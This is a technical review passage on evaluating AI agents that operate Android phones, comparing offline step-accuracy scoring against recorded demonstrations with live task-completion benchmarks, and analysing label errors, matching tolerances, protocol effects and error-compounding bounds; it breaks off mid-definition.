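# Offline next-action accuracy and live task completion as measures of phone-operating AI agents

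## How phone agents work and the two ways of scoring them

A phone agent is an AI model, with some supporting software, that operates a phone's apps through the screen. The user asks for something in ordinary language, such as sending a text message to a friend or adding a calendar entry, and the agent taps, scrolls and types to do it. Because it uses the same buttons and menus as a person, it can in principle work in apps that have no interface for other software.

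Researchers score these agents in two ways. In offline evaluation, the agent sees screens from a recorded human demonstration, and its score is the percentage of steps at which it picks the action the person took. The agent's choices are never carried out. In live evaluation, the agent controls a working phone or an emulator, which is software that runs a phone's operating system on a computer, and its score is the percentage of tasks it completes. Both methods are in current use, often in the same paper. For example, *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for the same agents.

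### Screen, model, action, new screen

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in standard agent-theory notation. At time t the device is in a state sₜ, which includes everything running on it. The agent receives only a partial view, the observation oₜ, which is typically the app in the foreground. It uses a rule called a policy, π(aₜ | oₜ, i), to select an action aₜ based on that observation and the user's instruction i. The policy is usually probabilistic, so the same screen can lead to different actions on different runs. The phone carries out the action and shows a new screen, and the agent chooses again. The sequence (o₀, a₀), (o₁, a₁), … is called a trajectory. It ends when the agent has fulfilled the instruction or reached a limit on the number of steps.

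The observation may be a screenshot, a text description of the screen, or both. Text descriptions come from Android's accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements meant mainly for screen readers and similar aids. The harness is the software around the model that supplies prompts, memory, step limits and the means to act. It usually adds a history of earlier steps, because one screen rarely shows everything that has happened so far.

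An agent chooses from a short list of actions: tapping an element, pressing and holding it, typing text, scrolling, going back, returning to the home screen, opening a named app, or waiting. It can also declare the task finished or impossible, which ends the attempt without changing anything on the phone. The model writes its choice as a line of structured text containing the type of action and its arguments, such as screen coordinates for a tap, a direction for a scroll, or the words to type. Some models first plan in phrases such as "click the submit button", which the harness then has to convert into coordinates, a step known as grounding. The phone may take a moment to respond, so a harness that captures the screen too early will give the model an outdated view.

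### Step accuracy, full-match rate and completion rate

An offline test goes through a recorded human demonstration. At each step, the agent receives the instruction and the recorded screen and proposes an action. The evaluator compares this with the reference action, which is the one the human took. It then moves on to the next recorded screen whatever the agent proposed, so a wrong action at one step does not affect the next.

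The history of earlier actions usually comes from the recording as well. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) notes that these actions most likely succeeded, since a person performed them, whereas an action on a real system can fail.

Suppose the test contains N recorded tasks. Task i has Tᵢ steps, and the agent's action matches the reference action at mᵢ of them. Then:

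Step accuracy = Σmᵢ / ΣTᵢ

Full-match rate = (number of tasks in which mᵢ = Tᵢ) / N

For a live test in which the agent attempts M tasks and completes C of them:

Completion rate = C / M

Step accuracy pools the steps of all tasks, so long tasks weigh more than short ones. If an agent matches both steps of a two-step task and four steps of an eight-step task, its step accuracy is 6/10, or 60%, and its full-match rate is 1/2, or 50%. The full-match rate counts whole tasks, as a completion rate does, but it is still an offline score. The agent must follow the demonstrator's exact route, within the matching rules, and it never encounters the results of its own actions.

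Papers do not use these names consistently. Li and colleagues call the two offline scores "step-wise accuracy" and "episode accuracy". Yu and colleagues use "SR", for success rate, in both settings. Their SR is the share of steps with the right action type and argument on recorded data, but the share of tasks completed on a live emulator, so the two SR columns are not directly comparable. Yu and colleagues also report two partial offline scores, one for the action type alone and one for whether a tap lands near the annotated point.

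### AndroidControl, a recorded test

Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google built AndroidControl, a standard dataset for offline evaluation. It holds 15,283 demonstrations of 14,548 different tasks in 833 Android apps, with an average of 5.5 steps each. Twenty paid annotators produced them over a year. They started from generic descriptions of app features, turned these into concrete tasks in apps they chose, and carried the tasks out on physical Pixel phones controlled through a web page. The software saved each action with the screenshots and accessibility trees.

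Each demonstration comes with instructions at two levels. The annotator first wrote a high-level goal, such as setting an alarm for 6 on Saturday mornings. Before each action, the annotator also typed a short description of it, such as "set the hours to 6", which became the low-level instruction for that step. The dataset can therefore test agents in two ways. In the high-level version, the agent gets only the goal and has to work out the next step. In the low-level version, it also gets the instruction for the current step, so it mainly has to find the right element on the screen. A step accuracy on AndroidControl is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

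To prepare the recordings for testing, Li and colleagues added a "finished" action to the end of every demonstration, because annotators had not recorded one. They also merged each typing action with the tap that selects the text field, since their agent does both at once. To see how well training carries over, they set aside separate groups of test demonstrations with apps, tasks or app categories that do not occur in the training data. Their matching rules are slightly looser than an exact match. For instance, a tap counts as correct if it falls anywhere inside the correct element.

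### AndroidWorld, a live test

AndroidWorld (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is a live counterpart with 116 tasks in 20 apps. Several of its developers also worked on AndroidControl. The apps are either part of Android, such as Settings and Contacts, or open-source programs for things such as notes, recipes, expenses and calendars.

The tasks are parameterised, meaning that each is a template with blanks. One template asks the agent to send a given message to a given phone number, and the software picks both at random before the attempt begins. Controlling the random seed lets testers give another agent the same values. Different values can require different actions. In the expense app, for example, some categories are visible at once while others appear only after a sideways scroll.

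Rawles and colleagues keep the phone's setup as constant as they can. Every attempt runs on an emulated Pixel 6 with Android 13, and the clock starts at 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023, so that "tomorrow" always means the same day. The open-source apps stay at fixed versions. None of the apps needs a login, and all can store their data on the device, where the test software can reach it.

Each task also has its own code for setting up, checking and cleaning up. For the text-message task, this code empties the phone's message database before the agent starts. The agent then works until it stops or reaches the step limit, which is typically twice the number of steps a human annotator needed. Afterwards the code searches the database for a message with the right phone number and text, then empties the database again. Other tasks start with decoys, such as extra files that the agent should leave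 alone.

The checks read the phone's state through the Android Debug Bridge (adb), a tool that gives a computer access to a phone's files, databases and settings. When the state is impractical to read, the checks inspect the elements on the screen instead, as with a timer that the agent should set but not start. Some tasks require the agent to answer a question, such as how many runs the user recorded this week, and the checks compare its answer with the expected one. A few tasks have two parts worth half a point each, so an average score on AndroidWorld can include partial credit.

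Because these checks test the outcome, the agent may reach it by any route. But they depend on the task being possible. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that the set-up code makes impossible tasks less likely, but that no automated process checks every random combination of values beforehand. An agent could therefore, in principle, fail a task that was impossible to complete.

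### An invented example: setting an alarm

In this invented example, a user asks for an alarm at 6 in the morning. The recorded demonstration takes five steps, leaving out the closing "finished" action for simplicity. The table lists what two agents propose for each recorded screen.

| Recorded step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the Clock app | Same action | Scrolls up to the list of all apps |
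| 2. Tap the Alarm tab | Same action | Scrolls sideways to the Alarm page |
| 3. Tap the plus button | Same action | Same action |
| 4. Tap 6 on the clock face | Same action | Taps the keyboard icon in order to type the hour |
| 5. Tap Save | Declares the task finished | Same action |

Agent A matches four of five steps, for a step accuracy of 80%. On a live phone, it would open the Clock app, start a new alarm, choose 6 o'clock and stop there, so no alarm would be set. Agent B matches two of five steps, for a step accuracy of 40%. On a live phone, it would find the Clock app in the list, scroll across to the Alarm page, tap the plus button, switch to the keyboard, type 6 and save. This would set the alarm in seven actions, two more than the demonstrator needed.

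The full-match rate does not repair the ranking, because neither agent matches the whole recording and both score zero.

Agent A's error loses it only one step out of five offline because every step has equal weight, even though completing the task depends on the last one. Agent B loses points for valid alternative actions, which advance the task but differ from the reference action. *MobiBench* (2025) calls the recorded sequence a "golden path" and likewise objects that a dataset with one annotated route penalises agents for taking another that is just as good. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own offline evaluation has this limitation and also gives no credit for correcting a mistake. *A3* (2025) objects that isolated recorded screens cannot test whether an agent adapts when an app changes or behaves unexpectedly.

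The example shows that the two scores can rank agents in opposite order, but not how often this happens. Agents that match more steps may still tend to complete more tasks. Rawles and colleagues regard live evaluation as the gold standard, but they describe scores from recorded data as stand-ins that correlate with real performance.

### Three settings for live evaluation

Live tests differ in how closely they resemble ordinary phone use. AndroidWorld runs open-source and built-in apps on an emulator. This gives the evaluator the most control, because the phone returns to a known state before each attempt and code can read the result directly, but it limits the choice of apps. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) explains that tests of this kind rely on system and open-source apps because evaluators often cannot read the data that commercial apps keep on their own servers.

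An emulator can also run commercial apps, such as those for shopping, travel and messaging. Resetting the emulator restores the phone but not the company's servers, so an order or a sent message may remain after the attempt, and the app's content can change between one agent's run and the next. *MobileBench-OL* (2026) avoids emulators, citing unstable apps, login difficulties and frequent crashes.

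Some developers build imitations of commercial apps instead. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) cites MobileGym and SimuWoB, which approximate the pages, databases and some functions of the originals. Evaluators can repeat and verify such tests, but the imitations differ from the real apps in their behavior and in the situations they present.

The setting closest to ordinary use is a physical phone with real apps and logged-in accounts, where the agent encounters changing content, interruptions and whatever state the account is in. *MobileBench-OL* uses three such phones, each with 80 apps and verified user accounts. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) presents MobileWorld-Real, which has 409 tasks in 104 apps on live Android devices.

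Checking the result is harder on physical phones because commercial apps usually don't let the evaluator's code read their internal state. A person or another AI model often has to judge from the trajectory whether the agent succeeded. Rawles and colleagues preferred to check results with code in AndroidWorld because human judges are hard to use at scale and model judges are not fully reliable. A completion rate measured on a physical phone can therefore reflect the judge's mistakes as well as the agent's.

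RealMobile, the physical-phone benchmark in the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), divides each task into sub-goals and awards partial credit instead of reporting a plain completion rate. Most of its tasks span several apps, and an agent that finishes its work in one app but fails in the next can still earn points.

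## Scoring against recorded demonstrations: reasons and sources of error

Researchers first scored phone agents offline because live attempts are hard to judge. *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later tests by providing 715,142 recorded demonstrations of 30,378 different instructions, along with code that compares an agent's actions with the recorded ones. Four of its five authors later worked on AndroidWorld.

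The people who recorded the demonstrations controlled emulated phones with a mouse and keyboard. Each demonstration began on a random screen, so they had to show how to reach the right app. They were told to act naturally and to avoid unrelated clicks and unnecessary scrolling. The recordings cover 159 apps and at least 198 websites, and average 6.5 steps.

An emulator can run such tasks live, but in 2023 it generally gave no reward signal to show automatically whether the agent had succeeded. A person could watch the agent instead, but Rawles and colleagues objected that this takes constant attention and that people make mistakes when judging actions in real time. They offered offline matching as a cheaper, reproducible alternative, and acknowledged that it was less accurate.

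### The original matching rules

For two actions to match, they must be of the same type. Rawles and colleagues add these rules for gestures:

- Two taps match if they are within 14% of the screen distance of each other. They also match if both fall on the same on-screen element, after the software has enlarged the element's box to 240% of its size.
- Two scrolls match if both are mainly vertical or both are mainly horizontal.

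The boxes come from software that detects text and icons in the screenshot, and it sometimes misreads them.

These rules allow large errors in position. If the 14% applies to screen height, a tap on a screen 15 centimetres tall can be off by about 2 centimetres in either direction and still match, which is enough to land on a neighbouring row in many menus. A scroll up also matches a scroll down, although one of them may lead away from the target. But the rules require the same method, so a press of the phone's back button does not match a tap on the app's own back arrow, even when both lead to the same screen.

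Rawles and colleagues calculate two scores from these matches. The first, partial match, is the number of matching actions in a task divided by its number of steps, averaged over tasks. Unlike step accuracy, it gives a short task as much weight as a long one. In the earlier example of a two-step and an eight-step task, step accuracy was 60%, but the average partial match would be 75%. The second score, complete match, is the same as the full-match rate.

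### The human check

To check whether the scores were meaningful, Rawles and colleagues ran one of their agents live and had people judge it. The agent was a neural network trained to imitate the recorded actions, and its input included the two previous steps. They used four test sets, limited to tasks in Google's own apps, such as Gmail, Photos and Settings. One set was a random sample, and the other three contained an Android version, subjects or verbs missing from the training data. The judges assessed an average of 86.5 episodes per set, or about 346 in all.

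Partial match tended to be higher on the test sets where the judges recorded more successes. Complete match was a lower bound on the judges' success rate, because the judges accepted valid alternative actions that the matching code rejected. The agent usually got the early steps right and made more mistakes later, so it could match over half of the steps while completing few tasks without error. Rawles and colleagues concluded that partial match was a reasonable approximation of success, especially for short tasks.

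The judges applied a stricter standard than a completion rate does. They passed an episode only if every action was right and the agent reached the goal. An agent that opened the wrong menu, went back and then finished the task would fail this check, although it would pass on AndroidWorld. The check therefore compared offline matching with error-free success.

The check also covered only one agent and four test sets, so it could not show whether matching ranks different agents correctly. The Google-apps portion of the dataset is also unusual because it has 625,542 recordings of only 306 instructions, or about 2,000 each. An agent trained on it has had far more practice with those instructions than it would have with a new request. Rawles and colleagues suggested that future tests be more lenient towards correct actions that differ from the demonstration.

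### Why researchers still use recordings

AndroidWorld's automatic checks have since addressed part of the original objection. But someone has to write the code that checks each task, and AndroidWorld covers far fewer apps than the AndroidControl recordings do.

For commercial apps the objection still holds. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersonalAlign*, test whether agents can use a person's past phone activity to interpret a vague instruction, for example by choosing the app that the person normally uses. They built their test from two months of records from 91 people, and its vague instructions span 130 apps. They give several reasons for scoring it mainly offline:

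- Many everyday apps cannot run on emulators because of privacy and security restrictions, so a live test would need physical phones.
- Android's programming interfaces cannot confirm that the agent did what the user wanted, so a person would have to inspect every attempt.
- Results vary with the version of the app, the model of phone and the conditions at the time.

Lyu and colleagues argue that live evaluation is not yet stable or scalable enough for their test. They accept that it would otherwise be suitable, because an agent can often fulfil a user's request in several ways.

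Logins also complicate live tests, but with recorded demonstrations they are a problem only during data collection. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, describe HyperTrack, a set of 16,080 demonstrations in 674 Chinese Android apps. The collectors used dedicated test accounts, and the release process removes or masks credentials, payment details and other personal information. Others can then test agents on the recordings without accounts or the apps themselves.

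HyperTrack leaves out apps with highly sensitive information, and its developers drop any episode they cannot reliably anonymise. An offline score on it therefore gives little information about how well an agent handles tasks such as banking.

Recordings also deal with changing content, because every agent gets the same screens, even if the tests are years apart. But the real app keeps changing, so a recording can become outdated, a limitation Rawles and colleagues mention for their own dataset.

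Recorded demonstrations also make it easier to run experiments that need many attempts. To study the effect of training data, Qu and colleagues trained 22 models, using two training methods on each of 11 amounts of data, and scored them on four test sets with a total of 2,365 demonstrations. A live version of the same study would take more than 52,000 attempts, each starting from a freshly prepared phone. In another experiment, they sampled a model's response 512 times at each of 3,438 recorded steps to see how consistent its choices were. On a live phone, they would have had to restore the app to the same state before every sample.

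### Recordings as training data

Recorded demonstrations are also useful for training, and a dataset collected for that purpose can supply a test with little extra work. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *UI-S1* that on a live phone the reward often comes only when the task is complete, which makes learning inefficient. Adding new tasks also means writing new checks or simulators, which can take more work than collecting good demonstrations. A recording provides a reference action for every step, so the model can receive a reward at each one.

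Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use public recordings this way in *GUI-Libra*. They assembled a training set of 81,000 steps and trained their models without a live device. During reinforcement learning, the reward depends mostly on whether the model's action matches the recorded one in type, text and position. An offline test makes much the same comparison on recordings kept out of training.

The need for training data partly explains why papers report offline scores so often, but it does not show that the scores are accurate. If training rewards a model for matching the demonstrator's action, the model may learn to select that action over another valid one. Its offline score would then rise even if it completed no more tasks.

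### Errors in the recorded answers

An offline test is also only as reliable as its reference actions. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 20% of AndroidControl has errors in action types or coordinates. For example, the data might record a scroll where the demonstrator tapped, or a point that is not on the element they used.

If a demonstration records the wrong action type, an agent that chooses the right action fails the step, however loose the position tolerance is. If the recorded coordinates are slightly off, a loose tolerance may keep the error from affecting the score. But if the recorded point lies on a neighbouring button, the correct tap can fail and a tap on the wrong button can pass.

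The overall effect on step accuracy is simple to calculate. Let e be the share of steps with a wrong reference action, p the agent's match rate on the correctly labelled steps, and q its match rate on the wrongly labelled ones. Then:

Measured step accuracy = (1 − e)p + eq

Suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong (e = 20%) and that agents never match a wrong label (q = 0). A perfect agent would score 80%. Two agents that match 75% and 65% of the correct labels would score 60% and 52%, so the errors would narrow the gap between them from ten points to eight but leave their order unchanged. However, an agent trained on recordings with the same kinds of error may have learned to reproduce them. Its q would then be above zero, and it would gain points for wrong actions.

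Wrong labels distort the full-match rate more, because a single one can cause a whole task to be scored incorrectly. If 20% of labels were wrong and the errors were independent, a task of AndroidControl's average length, 5.5 steps, would have only about a 29% chance (0.8^5.5) of having all its labels correct. Real errors may cluster in certain recordings, which would leave more tasks with fully correct labels.

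To reduce the problem, Yang and colleagues made a cleaned test set called AndroidControl-v2. They started with 500 steps that an earlier project, UGround, had sampled from AndroidControl. They used Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that reads images and text, to compare each recorded action with the low-level instruction for that step, and kept the 398 steps where the two matched. The main text of *GUI-Libra* describes this as correcting label errors, but the procedure in its appendix removes doubtful steps without relabeling them.

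The low-level instruction is good evidence of what the annotator meant to do, so this is a sensible way to find mistakes. It also avoids a weakness of the filter that Yang and colleagues used for their training data. That filter dropped a step if a smaller model matched the recorded action in fewer than three of ten attempts, so it could remove a step because it was hard or because the smaller model chose a valid alternative.

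Even so, the cleaned set has limits. The filter removed 102 of the 500 steps, or 20.4%, so the estimate that 20% of AndroidControl is wrong appears to rest on the judgement of the model that did the filtering, which can reject a good label or accept a bad one. Yang and colleagues also test that model and several of its relatives on the cleaned set, which may be missing steps that the model misreads. With only 398 steps left, chance variation alone gives a score near 50% a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

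Removing bad labels does not help with valid alternative actions, which are common: *MobiBench* counts an average of 2.95 valid actions per step.

### Tolerances for taps and text

Later tests use other rules instead of the 14% rule. AndroidControl's own rule accepts a tap anywhere inside the correct element, and HyperTrack uses boxes that its annotators drew by hand. Yang and colleagues use Android's accessibility tree to find the element nearest to the agent's tap, then check whether that element is the right one. They criticise two earlier projects, OS-Atlas and GUI-R1, for accepting any tap within a fixed distance of the target, because elements vary greatly in size.

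A fixed limit on the distance between the agent's tap and the demonstrator's can reject a correct tap on a large button. If a button runs the full width of the screen and the demonstrator tapped its centre, a tap near its left edge is almost half a screen away, although both taps press the button. When small icons are close together, the same limit can accept a tap on the icon next to the right one. The nearest-element rule avoids both errors, but it counts a tap on blank space beside a button as a tap on the button, whereas on a live phone that tap might do nothing.

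Typed text raises a similar question. Suppose the recorded search is "hotels in London" and the agent types "London hotels". HyperTrack requires an exact match, so this answer fails. The training reward in *GUI-Libra* uses word-level F1, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, and accepts anything above 0.5. Both of the agent's words appear in the three-word reference, so the F1 is 0.8 and the answer passes. The two phrases would bring up similar results in most search boxes, but a looser rule would be risky for a phone number or password.

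### The weight of each step

The same matches can produce different scores depending on the formula that combines them. Lyu and colleagues report ordinary step accuracy and a weighted score that counts earlier steps more, because an early mistake, such as opening the wrong app, can divert the whole attempt. With complete instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a step accuracy of 26.4% and a weighted score of 52.3%.

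Vague instructions also affect the two measures differently. When the instruction leaves out the user's preferences, GPT-5.1's step accuracy falls by about six points, to 20.3%, while its weighted score falls by more than 29 points, to 22.9%. This is consistent with agents making mistakes near the start of the task, where a missing preference often affects the choice of app.

### One model, three scores

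Such choices can change a single model's score considerably. Many developers of phone agents start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model that reads images and text. Its score on high-level AndroidControl is 52.7% in *UI-S1*, 61.4% in the study by Qu and colleagues and 46.5% in *GUI-Libra*.

All three papers also report how often the model chose the right type of action. Dividing the full score by that rate gives the share of those steps at which the model also got the details right, such as where to tap or what to type.

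| Paper | Right type of action | Right type and details | Details right when type is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 62.2% | 52.7% | 85% |
| Qu and colleagues | 73.5% | 61.4% | 84% |
| Yang and colleagues | 62.8% | 46.5% | 74% |

Judging from the last column, the scores seem to differ for more than one reason. The model gets the details right at about the same rate in the first two papers, so nearly all of the gap between their scores comes from how often it gets the type of action right. The first and third papers have almost the same share of correct types, so the gap between them comes from the details.

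#### Excluded steps

The figure for action types is probably higher partly because Qu and colleagues leave out every step at which the demonstrator opened an app by name. Some models have no such action and have to find the app's icon instead. When Yang and colleagues remove the open-app action from the list in the prompt, their model typically scrolls to look for the app. Scrolling is reasonable on a live phone, but it does not match a recorded "open app" step.

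The effect could be large. If app-opening steps made up 15% of a test and the model missed all of them, including them would lower a score of 61.4% to about 52%. The real effect depends on how many such steps there are and how many the model gets right.

Qu and colleagues also omit steps where the model proposes an action the benchmark lacks, so these steps do not count as errors. They report a result only if at least 95% of the steps remain. For a score of 61.4%, this second exclusion could add at most about three points.

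One of the agents that Rawles and colleagues tested in 2023 used the language model PaLM 2 and could tap only on elements that the software had detected. In a third of the episodes in their standard test, the demonstrator had tapped somewhere else at least once, so the agent could not match the whole recording. Its partial match score was 39.6% overall and 58% on the actions it could perform. Which figure is fairer depends on the purpose, because the 58% is closer to the model's skill at choosing among its available actions, while the 39.6% also reflects the limits of the rest of the agent.

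#### Prompts and settings

Qu and colleagues give each model the prompt format and sampling settings that its developers recommend. Yang and colleagues aim to test all models under one protocol and set each model to produce its most probable output. A common protocol removes one source of difference between models, but it may suit some of them better than others.

One team's tests of a single setting show how large such effects can be. Qu and colleagues tested MiMo-VL-7B-SFT, another general-purpose model, which can write out its reasoning before it acts. Switching this reasoning off raised its score from 65.8% to 69.0% on high-level AndroidControl, and from 56.6% to 70.3% on GUI Odyssey, a set of recorded tasks that move between apps.

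The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each step. The 46.5% in *GUI-Libra* is for one attempt, and it rises to 58.5% when a step counts as correct if any of four attempts matches the recorded action. The level of instruction has a larger effect. With a low-level instruction for each step, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 67.8% in *GUI-Libra* and 85.1% in the study by Qu and colleagues.

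#### Labels and sample size

The cleaned labels in *GUI-Libra* cannot easily explain why its figure is the lowest, because removing wrong labels should raise a score. Other differences must lower the score by more than the cleaning raises it. A stricter rule for taps could explain the lower share of correct details, as could a different way of supplying the screen or reading the model's coordinates. Chance may also contribute, since the 6.2-point gap between 46.5% and 52.7% is only slightly larger than the margin of error for 398 steps. The gap of almost 15 points between 46.5% and 61.4% is much too large for chance alone.

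The three papers do not vary these choices one at a time, so their published scores do not reveal how much each contributes.

#### Changes in ranking

Published scores suggest that protocols affect some models more than others, so comparisons between models can depend on the protocol. Aguvis-7B, a model trained to operate phones and computers, scores slightly higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *UI-S1* (54.2% against 52.7%) but much lower in *GUI-Libra* (37.7% against 46.5%). UI-TARS-1.5-7B, another specialised model, leads Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 7.7 points in the results of Qu and colleagues but trails it by 1.3 points in *GUI-Libra*. The 1.3-point gap is within the margin of error, but chance is a less likely explanation for the loss of the 7.7-point lead.

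Published tables can also contain ordinary mistakes. Qu and colleagues list identical scores, to two decimal places, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and UI-TARS-2B-SFT on five of their six tests, probably because of a copying error. Their table gives Qwen2.5-VL-3B 62.6% on high-level AndroidControl, which is higher than the larger 7B model's score. The other two papers give the 3B model 38.9% and 36.4%.

Comparisons are therefore safest within one paper, where one team has tested the models in the same way. Yang and colleagues trained GUI-Libra-7B from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and it scores 59.3% on their test, 12.8 points more than the original model. But Qu and colleagues report 61.4% for the original model, so a comparison across the two papers would suggest that the training lowered accuracy.

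## What step accuracy implies about completion in theory

Even a step accuracy free of labelling and matching errors leaves open how many whole tasks the agent would complete. A common first estimate multiplies the chances of success at each step. Suppose the agent succeeds at every step with the same probability p, the steps are independent, and it can never repair an error. It then completes a task of H steps with probability:

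p × p × … × p = p^H

With 90% accuracy per step, this power rule gives 35% for a ten-step task (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how long language models can carry out a task without failing, derives the rule from these assumptions and rearranges it to find the longest task the agent can complete with success rate s, which has H = ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The last column below uses this formula with s = 50%.

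| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 3.1 steps |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 6.6 steps |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13.5 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 69 steps |

Under this rule, a small difference in step accuracy becomes a large difference over a whole task. *UItron* (2025), which presents a model for operating phones and computers, reports a similar pattern in recorded tests. Models with higher step accuracy also had higher full-match rates, and the gaps between models were much wider in full-match rate than in step accuracy.

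### The power rule and one published result

The power rule predicts the general pattern more reliably than the exact numbers. *UI-S1* reports a step accuracy of 52.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on high-level AndroidControl, whose demonstrations average 5.5 steps. The rule predicts that the model will match every step in about 3% of tasks (0.527^5.5 ≈ 0.03), but the paper reports 9.8%. Another prompt gives 9.1%, so the choice of prompt does not explain the gap.

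One likely reason is that tasks vary in length. An agent gains more full matches on short tasks than it loses on long ones. If half of the tasks had three steps and half had eight, the average would still be 5.5, but an agent with 52.7% accuracy at every step would fully match 14.6% of the short tasks and 0.6% of the long ones, or 7.6% overall.

Differences in difficulty between tasks have the same effect. Suppose all tasks have the average length, and the agent's step accuracy is 70% on half of them and 35.4% on the rest. The average is again 52.7%, but the full-match rate is about 7%, nearly all of it from the easier half.

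Uneven difficulty within a task has the opposite effect. An agent that gets one step right 90% of the time and another 10% of the time averages 50% accuracy, but it gets both right only 9% of the time. With the same average accuracy and two equally hard steps, it would get both right 25% of the time. One difficult step in every task could therefore push the full-match rate below the power rule's prediction.

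Without the assumption of independence, step accuracy only loosely limits the full-match rate. If all tasks have H steps and step accuracy is a, the full-match rate can be as low as 1 − H(1 − a), or zero if that is negative, and as high as a. For example, an agent with 90% step accuracy on ten-step tasks could match none of them if it made one error in every task, or 90% of them if it got every step wrong in the other 10%.

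The two scores in *UI-S1* also come from different set-ups. For step accuracy, the model receives the reference history. For the full-match rate, it receives its own earlier actions and reasoning, and the test ends at the first mismatch, so the actions in its history always match the demonstrator's. Having its own reasoning in the history may help the model, since Qu and colleagues find that step accuracy consistently rises when the history includes a model's own output from the steps it matched.

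The change of history could also affect some models more than others. In *UI-S1*, UI-TARS-7B has a step accuracy of 72.5%. The power rule predicts 17% full matches at that accuracy, but the reported rate is 14.0%. UI-S1-7B, which Lu and colleagues trained, has a lower step accuracy (68.2%) but a higher full-match rate (16.3%). They trained it with its own outputs in the history, so the full-match test resembles its training more closely.

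### From matching a recording to completing a task

Predicting live completion with the power rule requires setting p to the probability of a valid action on the screens that the agent reaches, rather than to step accuracy. Valid alternative actions make this probability higher than step accuracy, while unfamiliar screens may make it lower. The rule also does not account for the agent repairing some of its mistakes, which it may do.

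*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the power rule as only a baseline for these reasons. It cites an experiment in which a model's later accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong outputs into its history. It also cites repeated runs of Toolathlon, a test of agents that call software tools. When an agent departed from the usual sequence of calls, its chance of departing again at the next call was 22.7 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the model and the task.

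This clustering of errors can raise or lower completion. If average accuracy stays the same, clustering puts the errors into fewer attempts, so more attempts have none. But a recorded test measures accuracy with a history of correct actions. If mistakes on a live phone make further mistakes more likely, average accuracy there will be lower than in the recorded test.

Recovering from errors raises completion, although agents may not be good at it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that across 2,518 trajectories in the TRAVERSE collection, agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely noticed their own errors. The paper also models an attempt as clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. In this model, survival over a long task depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error and returns to the clean condition.

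*OpenCUA* (2025), which studies agents for desktop computers, argues that offline and live scores should correlate when the step limit is low, because agents have less room to recover from mistakes. With a limit of 15 steps, it finds that live completion rises roughly as a power of offline step accuracy. This resembles the power rule, but the researchers fitted the curve to measured completion rates instead of deriving it from task length. Their offline test also accepts several valid actions at each step, so the same curve need not apply to tests with only one reference action per step.

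### Distribution shift and compounding errors

In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's actions. The central problem in the theory is distribution shift, the difference between the screens in the recorded data and those the agent reaches by its own actions when it leaves the recorded path. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this shift can make errors grow with the square of the task's length.

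*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result. If the learner has error rate ε in the situations that the expert encounters, and each step of a T-step task costs between 0 and 1, the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. One factor of T arises because the learner can make its first error at any of T steps, and the other because every step after that error may go wrong too.

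If errors had no effect on later steps, the expected number of errors would be Tε. At an error rate of 2%, that is 0.2 errors over ten steps, compared with a limit of 2 under the quadratic bound. Doubling the length of the task doubles the expected number to 0.4 and quadruples the limit to 8.

Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen (2006) in which this kind of growth occurs. A system predicts a sequence, using each item to predict the next. During training it always receives the correct previous item, much as a phone agent receives the reference history in an offline test. After training, it must use its own previous prediction. At a 2% error rate, the formula for this example gives about 1 expected mistake over ten items and 3.3 over twenty.

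The bound gives the worst-case number of mistakes, not the number of failed tasks. The chance that the learner ever leaves the expert's path is at most Tε, which grows only linearly with task length. How many of those departures end in failure depends on which mistakes the learner can correct.

Ross and colleagues include this in another bound, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε. If the expert can always get back on track within a few steps, u stays small and the cost grows roughly in proportion to T. On a phone, one press of the back button may be enough to leave the wrong menu, but a message sent to the wrong person may be impossible to undo.

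However, ε in this second bound is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches, which an ordinary offline test does not measure. DAgger, the training method that Ross and colleagues propose, addresses the problem by running the learner, having the expert give the right action in each situation it reaches, and adding those answers to the training data. For a phone agent, this would mean running the agent live and having someone label each screen it visits with the right action.

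The quadratic bound is also too loose to be useful at the step accuracies of many phone agents. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has an error rate of 47.3%, it allows up to 11.8 mistakes in a five-step task.

### A bound for phone agents

Yang and colleagues give a bound in *GUI-Libra* that deals with both distribution shift and valid alternative actions:

J ≥ 1 − H·C·(1 − M − η)

They define a state, s, broadly enough to include the instruction and the agent's history as well as the screen. The other symbols are:

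- J is the probability that the agent completes the task within H steps.
- H is the maximum number of steps.
- M is the probability that the agent chooses the demonstrator's action, averaged over the recorded states. Offline step accuracy estimates it.
- η (eta) is the probability that the agent chooses a valid alternative action, averaged over the same states. A test with one reference action per step cannot observe it.
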